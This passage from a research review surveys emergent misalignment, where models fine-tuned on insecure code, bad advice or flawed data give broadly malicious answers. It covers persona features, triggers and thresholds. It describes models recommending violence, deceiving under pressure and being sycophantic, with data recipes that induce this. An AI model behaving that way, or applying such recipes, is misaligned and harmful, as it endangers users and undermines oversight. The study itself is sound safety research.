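Experiments on models that rarely refused requests to begin with support this reply. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

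In the base-model test, the trained model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed the questions in a template for a web application. Some answers were then hard to classify, such as code that makes a web page display "join my cult", which is both insecure and misaligned. The researchers raised the coherence cutoff to 95 and checked the remaining answers by hand, but they still advise caution about the exact rates.

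### Number sequences and the format of questions

Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment with data that contained no code or advice. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. Its answers often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They removed the system prompt and trained GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences that remained. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to some of the eight questions. Models trained on sequences that GPT-4o had written with a helpful system prompt, or with none, gave almost no misaligned answers.

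The effect was strongest when the questions resembled the training data. In the version closest to that data, the researchers put a few random numbers before each question and asked for an answer of three to seven words, separated by commas.

GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to respond in JSON, a common data format, or as Python text. The Python template increased the rate in every insecure-code model the researchers tested, including some that had seemed unaffected when they answered in ordinary prose. A low rate of misaligned answers in ordinary prose is therefore weak evidence that the training did no harm.

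### Bad advice produces higher rates

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example, the user asks what gear matters most for white-water kayaking, and the assistant replies that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. Qwen models with 32 billion parameters then gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a Qwen model trained on insecure code.

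The models trained on the advice datasets also stayed more coherent. Fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent, compared with 33% for the insecure-code model, which often replied to unrelated questions with code.

In Soligo (2025), GPT-4o generated such data by listing subtopics for each subject, writing harmless questions about them and giving every question both a subtly incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answers provided a control with exactly the same questions, which the comparison of secure and insecure code lacked.

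Researchers at OpenAI tested a wider range of subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and paired them with wrong answers. The wrong answers caused a similar amount of misalignment in all eight subjects, and more than insecure code did. The researchers attribute this to how they generated the wrong answers, not to anything special about code.

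They also compared obvious errors with subtle ones. The obvious errors were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones included more technical detail. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment, and they are also harder to catch by reading the data.

Rates also vary with the model. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues give these figures from *Thought Crime* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers:

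| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | Not given | 48% |

Some readers doubt that bad advice has a broad effect. One argued in the comments on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the results show how hard it is for misalignment to cross from one domain to another. The researchers replied that they define domains by subject, so a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin has crossed into a new domain if it then gives bad answers unrelated to medicine.

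The objection has some force, because several of the eight test questions ask for personal advice, as the training questions do. A model that has learned to give bad advice about health needs to generalize only a little to give bad advice about money or marriage. But this similarity can't explain the GPT-4.1 results, where training on insecure code did as much damage as training on bad medical advice.

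### Disputes over how to measure it

The *Nature* referee who raised the refusal direction also criticised the measurements. The test was small, with eight selected questions and 48 preregistered ones, and every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions only about 3% of the time or less. The referee wanted more questions, lower sampling temperatures (which make a model's answers less random) and a comparison of the judge with human graders.

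Betley and colleagues answered some of these points with new results. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions much more often than GPT-4o did. Misaligned answers also appeared at lower temperatures, with no clear pattern. To address the number of questions, they cited two larger public benchmarks on which the insecure-code models also did worse.

Their defence of the judge was weaker. They had tested it on another model, and it could distinguish answers given under an evil system prompt from those given under a helpful one, but this is much easier than grading borderline answers. They had also read a number of answers themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, though they noted some failures. They did not report a measure of agreement with independent human graders.

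They also argued that the exact rate isn't very important, because the paper's main contribution was showing that the effect exists. In their view, a model that tells users to commit suicide even a few percent of the time is a serious problem. This is a fair reply for the original finding, since GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before fine-tuning. It is less helpful for later research that uses the same questions and judge to compare datasets and models, because those comparisons depend on the rates.

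Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, read answers by hand and concluded that the usual method overestimates the effect because it counts several types of answer that they don't consider emergent. They say this doesn't invalidate their own results. Domingues and colleagues followed Hao and Andrews when setting conditions for emergent misalignment.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

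Domingues and colleagues' benchmark addresses several of the referee's complaints. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours, and two judges from different companies. The researchers trained eight open models on 13 flawed datasets each. For each behaviour $b$, they measured the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ is the rate of the behaviour before training and $r_b'$ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2.

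This formula makes changes in already common behaviours look large. On prompts that press a model to deny something it knows, Gemma-4-31B was deceptive about 70% of the time before any flawed training. After that training, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average, which the formula converts to a shift of 0.425.

The datasets had clearly different effects. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems both produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics dataset increased deception by 0.31, so testing with only the eight questions would have missed both harms. The models trained on wrong mathematics also became worse at arithmetic, but across all the datasets, loss of ability was only weakly related to deception.

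Models with the same rate on the eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Domingues and colleagues also cite OpenAI's experiments, in which training on insecure code tended to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on wrong advice tended to produce harmful recommendations. The original rate still predicts the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 104 combinations of model and dataset.

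The results also support the distinction between misalignment and lost refusals. Two of the Gemma models became more misaligned on average while refusing slightly more often. When the researchers trained models on correct answers to the same questions, average misalignment barely changed.

Using two judges did not settle the dispute over grading, because the judges may share some errors. They agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80) but less well with a human annotator (about 0.6 for each). Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

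Two recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, appeared to resist the effect. However, two of the 13 datasets directly teach hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the benchmark also measures. The last two columns of this table show how well each model learned those behaviours.

| Model | Average shift, all datasets | Hallucination after training on it | Sycophancy after training on it |
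|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two models that seemed resistant had barely learned the flawed behaviours, at least on subjects absent from the training data, though this was a rough check with only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy. A model that hasn't learned a behaviour can't carry it over to other tasks, so the low scores may not mean that newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B learned little because its design differs from the others' and the LoRA adapters left one of its main pathways untouched in 48 of its 64 layers.

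At the other end of the table, Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may be due to the model becoming less capable rather than more malicious.

### The word "emergent"

The referee also objected to the name "emergent misalignment". The referee thought the effect didn't fit the meaning of emergence in the study of complex systems, and that "narrow-to-wide misalignment" would have described it without the hype. Betley and colleagues first replied that changing the term would be impractical because other papers already used it. They later gave a better argument, using a common machine learning definition in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

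The evidence that larger models become misaligned more often is mixed. In the supplement to their article, Betley and colleagues report more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. Turner and colleagues found that the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in the Gemma family. However, they also produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that weak models cannot become misaligned in this way.

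Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. The supplement cites two studies in which Qwen3-32B became more misaligned than Qwen3-8B, but in the benchmark the smaller model shifted more (0.236 against 0.197). The test questions probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement, since the original eight questions ranked the benchmark's models in nearly the same order. The training data and settings also differed, and with one training run per dataset, a gap that small could be due to chance.

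## Explanations for the spread from a narrow task to general behaviour

When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the training loss measured only how well the model predicted that code. A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved as before would have scored just as well as one that also recommended hiring a hitman, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the rest of the model's behaviour changed.

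Shared weights partly explain the spread, because an update made for one request also affects answers to others. But training on secure code changes the same weights and produced essentially no misaligned answers. An explanation therefore also has to cover why flawed code pushes a model towards malice in particular.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contrasts two kinds of explanation. In the inference account, bad answers are evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and training shifts the model towards writing like that author on every subject. In the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

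### A character learned in pretraining

The persona account is a version of the inference account. Pretraining text comes from careful experts, con artists, fictional villains and many other voices. A model can predict this text better if it represents who is writing, because someone who gives reckless medical advice will probably be reckless about money too. In the persona account, fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining who would give such answers.

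Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work. Suppose the author of a set of answers $D$ is either malicious or careful. The odds after $n$ examples, each with a request $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$, are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{careful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{malicious})}{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{careful})}$$

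Suppose the odds that an author is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author writes insecure code 80% of the time but a careful one only 5%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by 16, so after three examples they are about 4 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user asks for vulnerable code for a security course, both authors would supply it, so the odds hardly move. This fits the control in which that request largely removed the broad misbehaviour. This is only an analogy, since training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate these odds.

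### Persona features in GPT-4o

Researchers at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token, so people can often work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. The autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

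The researchers narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o and its misaligned versions 44 prompts and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one to the original model's activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is called steering.
3. They kept the 10 features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
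4. They examined the texts that activated those 10 most strongly.

The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) that tell the model to play a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

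The researchers selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is expected. Two other results are better evidence for the persona account. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were also still in the top 100 when the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts.

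The researchers also trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding them for bad advice. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, yet these models also became broadly misaligned. They took this as a sign that training draws on something already in the model. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

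More than one persona seems to be involved. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This could help explain why Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in different ways.

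### Open models and the origin of the features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and about a fifth of them caused it when added to a normal model. For each model, the table compares the misalignment rate produced by the most effective feature with the highest rate produced by fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice.

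| Model | Misaligned answers with the best feature | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so general disruption from steering is an unlikely cause. But the features that rose most during fine-tuning were not the ones that caused the most misalignment, so a large increase doesn't show that a feature matters.

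Fine-tuning also weakened features linked to refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. In a Llama model trained on bad medical data, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Emergent misalignment may therefore involve losing the assistant character as well as gaining a malicious one.

To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the search shows only what kind of text might have shaped the features.

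Training on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned them up and paired them with suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised the rate to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Training on questions and answers inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

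Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. This would explain why villain stories did little as raw text, since they don't show an assistant acting like a villain. But the difference could also come from the structure of the new answers or the phrasing of model-written text.

### Why the general change may be easier to learn

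The persona account leaves open why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad answers on only one subject. Soligo and colleagues studied this question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice develop a shared direction for general misalignment. Ordinary training didn't produce a model that misbehaved only on the training subject, but they were able to train one by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere.

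Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution had a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one. It was also more stable, meaning that its performance fell less when they perturbed it. Finally, it had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model already relies on.

A toy model shows why training might prefer the general solution. Suppose a score determines how strongly a model favours a harmful answer, and only two activations feed into it. One is shared across subjects and equals 3 on every request. The other equals 1 on coding requests and 0 on everything else. If training changes the two weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the score changes by

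$$\text{coding: } 3\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \qquad\qquad \text{medical: } 3\Delta_1$$

Training on insecure code needs to raise the coding score by 6. A rule limited to code must leave the medical score alone, so $\Delta_1 = 0$ and $\Delta_2 = 6$, a weight change of length 6. But gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its activation, three units of $\Delta_1$ for every unit of $\Delta_2$. It reaches the target at $\Delta_1 = 1.8$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, a change of length

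$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.9$$

This change is less than a third as large as the one for the narrow rule, and it raises the medical score by 5.4. The model has learned to give harmful medical answers even though its training data contained no medical questions. If the data also included medical questions with good answers, training would have to keep $\Delta_1$ near zero, and the model would learn the narrow rule.

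The persona account is compatible with this argument because the shared direction could represent a malicious character. The toy model shows why training would use that direction.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning rate in cycles during training to look for safer solutions. They found none that was clearly safer at a similar training loss, although they acknowledge that their runs may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. They could also use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict between 22% and 52% of the variation in how badly it would answer each test question. This suggests that the spread depends partly on the original model.

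The timing of misalignment is harder to reconcile with the toy model, in which the coding and medical scores rise together. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code, saving copies during training. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three more did once. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment was detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has mostly learned the task.

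However, a model counted as misaligned only when its answers were significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code, so a small shift in probabilities could begin earlier without showing up in the answers. The toy model also doesn't explain why most of the open models never became misaligned. The code-specific activation might be stronger relative to the shared one in those models, but nobody has shown this.

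### Removing the persona during training

Most persona studies find their features by comparing a normal model with one that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, instead looks for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the described speaker.

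For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf found the four directions that captured most of these differences. The subspaces spanned by each set of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent recklessness in much the same way on every subject.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations:

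$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, so $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of the activation in that subspace. Nadaf also tried adding the subspace to an untouched model and blocking it in the weight updates.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
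| Add it to an untouched model, at increasing strength | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | 0% with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary training |

The first two results suggest that the model needs this subspace to become misaligned in training, and that activating it is enough to cause misalignment without training. The third result doesn't necessarily conflict with them, because even when weight updates in one direction are blocked, updates elsewhere in the network can lead later layers to produce activations in that direction. Nadaf also trained different sets of weights in the activation and gradient experiments, so where the projection was applied isn't the only difference between them.

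The 0.0% has a serious weakness as evidence about spread, because the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The model's score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have removed the ability to play any bad character, or just the ability to learn bad advice. Nadaf also based the bad-advice score and the misalignment rate on the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all answers more aligned would have lowered both. The experiment covers only one model.

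*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* identified a small set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and pruned them, setting them to zero, before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give bad advice on the training subject, but they misbehaved less on other subjects. Pruning weights identified with one subject often reduced the spread from another, which suggests that part of the mechanism is shared across subjects and separate from the narrow task.

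### Gradients and nearby features

If insecure code and malicious answers rely on the same internal structure, training on either should change the weights in similar ways. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), using the kind of gradient comparison that He and colleagues used on harmless data. They asked two models already misaligned by insecure code questions unrelated to programming and collected the harmful answers. They then measured how closely the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched the gradients of those answers.

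The reported probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. The link is strong in Mistral and weak in Qwen, although both models had trained on insecure code.

Reddy and colleagues describe the secure and insecure examples as closely matched, but few of the prompts are the same, so some of the difference could come from the prompts. The gradients also came from models that had already become misaligned, so they don't show how the link formed.

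Another explanation relies on the geometry of features. A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions (called superposition), so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

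In this account, strengthening the features of insecure code would also strengthen nearby toxic features, whether or not a persona connects them. Zhang and colleagues report a related finding that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. But features may lie close together because the same kinds of people wrote the text that contains them, in which case the geometric and persona explanations would describe the same thing.

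### Does the refusal direction explain the effect?

One *Nature* referee thought the refusal direction could readily explain the effect, and wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the direction's earlier discovery "severely limits" the paper's claim to novelty.

If training on insecure code worked by removing refusals, as the objection claims, the resulting models should comply with most harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests should also give malicious answers to harmless questions. In comparisons with control models, Betley and colleagues found neither, which supports their reply that lost refusals are a different failure.

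OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, which should not happen if the cause were the loss of learned refusals. With reinforcement learning, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

In the pruning study, removing the weights that support answers to harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment, while removing the weights linked to emergent misalignment did. Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests therefore depend on at least partly different weights.

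Safety features may still contribute to the spread. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening a Qwen feature for safety and consent warnings cut the rate of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 20.7% to 2.5%. Weakened safety features could make a malicious character more likely to emerge, even though the loss of refusals can't explain that character.

The referee also argued that the model "just infers a latent objective" from the insecure code and applies it elsewhere. This explanation is fairly close to the persona account, but Betley and colleagues objected to the word "objective". They said the models' varied misbehaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal, and that telling a model it would gain or lose points made no important difference.

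The referee also doubted the persona account, partly because only a minority of answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that several personas may be active for each request and that which one shapes the answer may be random, though they called this an intuition and not a rigorous explanation.

### Misalignment from examples in a prompt

Researchers can use in-context learning to test whether emergent misalignment requires training. They put examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern without any change to its weights. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment from in-context examples in their original tests with insecure code.

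Schreiber and Goldstein report that Afonin and colleagues found misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time when the prompt contained examples of bad medical or security advice, while examples of insecure code still produced none. The automatic judge in that study agreed fairly well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappas of 0.68 and 0.75).

So some spread can happen without changing the weights. This favours the inference account, since examples in a prompt can also be evidence about who is answering. The accumulation account can't explain this result because it concerns the side effects of weight updates. But a model given a series of bad answers may only be continuing the pattern, and several of the usual test questions resemble the examples because they ask for advice. Insecure code is a better test because it resembles the questions less, and the effect disappears when the examples are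 insecure code. A few code samples may be too weak as evidence, or the spread from code may require training.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The persona account predicts that the apparent motive behind an answer matters even when the answer stays the same. GPT-4o's results in the security-course control fit this prediction, but the result for Qwen2.5-14B is less clear. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the probability of misaligned answers. Ordinary insecure code raised that probability more than the security-course version did on 69% of the test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the total effect. A first step on harmless chat data pushed slightly more directly towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code.

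After 375 steps, the models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The persona account predicts the opposite. The rates are low enough that chance could explain the reversal, but much of the early rise in misaligned answers evidently has nothing to do with motive.

The inference and accumulation accounts also make different predictions about spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects. The inference account predicts more general misalignment, because recklessness about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to come from the author's character than from anything specific to one subject. The accumulation account predicts that the effect will be diluted.

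Nadaf tested this with four subjects. Training on all four together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained adapters did, as the inference account predicts. But the comparison reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of good answers. The models' actual answers were misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects and 15.4% on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on only code and financial advice gave 41.0%, so the choice of subjects may matter more than the number.

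Under the geometry account, training on a text whose features lie close enough to toxic ones should cause some misalignment, even when the text's author plainly means well. The persona account predicts little or no misalignment in that case.

A more direct test of the persona account would be to remove stories about villains and abuse from the pretraining data and see whether flawed fine-tuning data then causes less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run this experiment. A test that needs fewer resources would be to look for Nadaf's subspace in a model that has had only pretraining. Nadaf used a model already trained as an assistant, so the subspace could have come from that training. Betley and colleagues' base model became misaligned without assistant training, which suggests that pretraining supplies at least part of what is needed for misalignment to emerge.

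## Flawed data that arises in ordinary training

According to the *Peer Review File*, one of *Nature*'s referees twice objected to the insecure-code experiment because few companies would fine-tune a model on 6,000 pieces of code that all contain security holes. In the second round of review, the referee described a more realistic case, in which a small share of a company's examples is unsafe by accident, and complained that Betley and colleagues hadn't tested it.

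Betley and colleagues conceded that developers who curate their data carefully are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. But they considered accidental contamination a realistic risk, especially when a model with unnoticed faults writes the training data for another. They also pointed to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

### How much flawed data does it take?

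In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed sound and flawed answers. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, mild misalignment appeared at 75%. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower limit, because attackers in earlier studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was flawed, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

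*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which GPT-4o seemed more tolerant of wrong answers. The paper's graphs for finance, health and law show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and its graph for code shows none at any share. But the text describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another.

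The testing method may explain part of the higher threshold. Ouyang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer. A model that would normally give a malicious answer one time in five could then appear completely safe.

Honesty may decline with a much smaller share of flawed data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into Alpaca and tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one test scenario, a model has information that a product is under investigation for harmful substances and must answer customers' questions about it. When wrong answers made up 1% of the training data, the honesty score fell 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models.

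The evidence is weaker on a second benchmark, which measures deception in a model's reasoning and answers. Qwen was deceptive 18.9% of the time after training on Alpaca alone and 22.8% when 2% of the data was flawed. These rates are consistent with 34 and 41 deceptive answers out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's rate did not rise steadily with the share of flawed data. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

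The gap between code and health advice may come more from the form of the data than from its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of training examples while keeping their meaning reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on flawed data for each combination of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving medical advice or summarising financial text. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. Several of the standard test questions ask for advice, so they may detect damage from bad advice better than damage from bad code.

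Flawed examples also differ in their effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed. The most influential examples differed between models. So a company that knows 5% of its data is flawed can't predict the damage from that figure alone.

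### Sound data can hide the damage

A model trained on mixed data may show a low misalignment rate only because the test questions don't resemble the flawed examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual eight questions, with and without a system prompt telling them to format their answers as Python strings.

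| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Both models looked almost entirely safe without the coding prompt, even when 90% of their training data was insecure code, but with it they gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the flawed training data.

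In the toy model described earlier, adding good answers on other subjects to the training data produces a narrower rule. Here, that rule seems to apply to any prompt that looks like a coding task.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 6,000 recipes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish but no others. GPT-4o trained on a version with 20% fish dishes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

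Conditional misalignment also appears in the security-course control, which had seemed to cause almost no broad misbehaviour. When the test prompts mentioned preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a version trained on secure code gave almost none. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

### Narrow datasets as a stand-in for real training

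A separate argument about realism concerns the inside of the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow datasets, including bad medical and financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

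$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at token $j$ of text $i$. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made it write text like its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista by talking about high-growth stocks. If training had affected only the relevant subject, the average should have contained little information about that subject.

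An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces, and adding a tenth as much unrelated text to a narrow dataset weakened the traces considerably. The researchers therefore doubt that models trained on narrow data are good substitutes for models that went through realistic training.

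This is a strong reason to be cautious about studies that look for emergent misalignment inside a network, because the effects they find may be larger and clearer than those in real products. It is weaker evidence that the misbehaviour itself would disappear. The mixing experiments used models trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes, and in one model the extra text also weakened the false beliefs. Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved after much heavier dilution, but only with the right prompt.

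### Errors that people made

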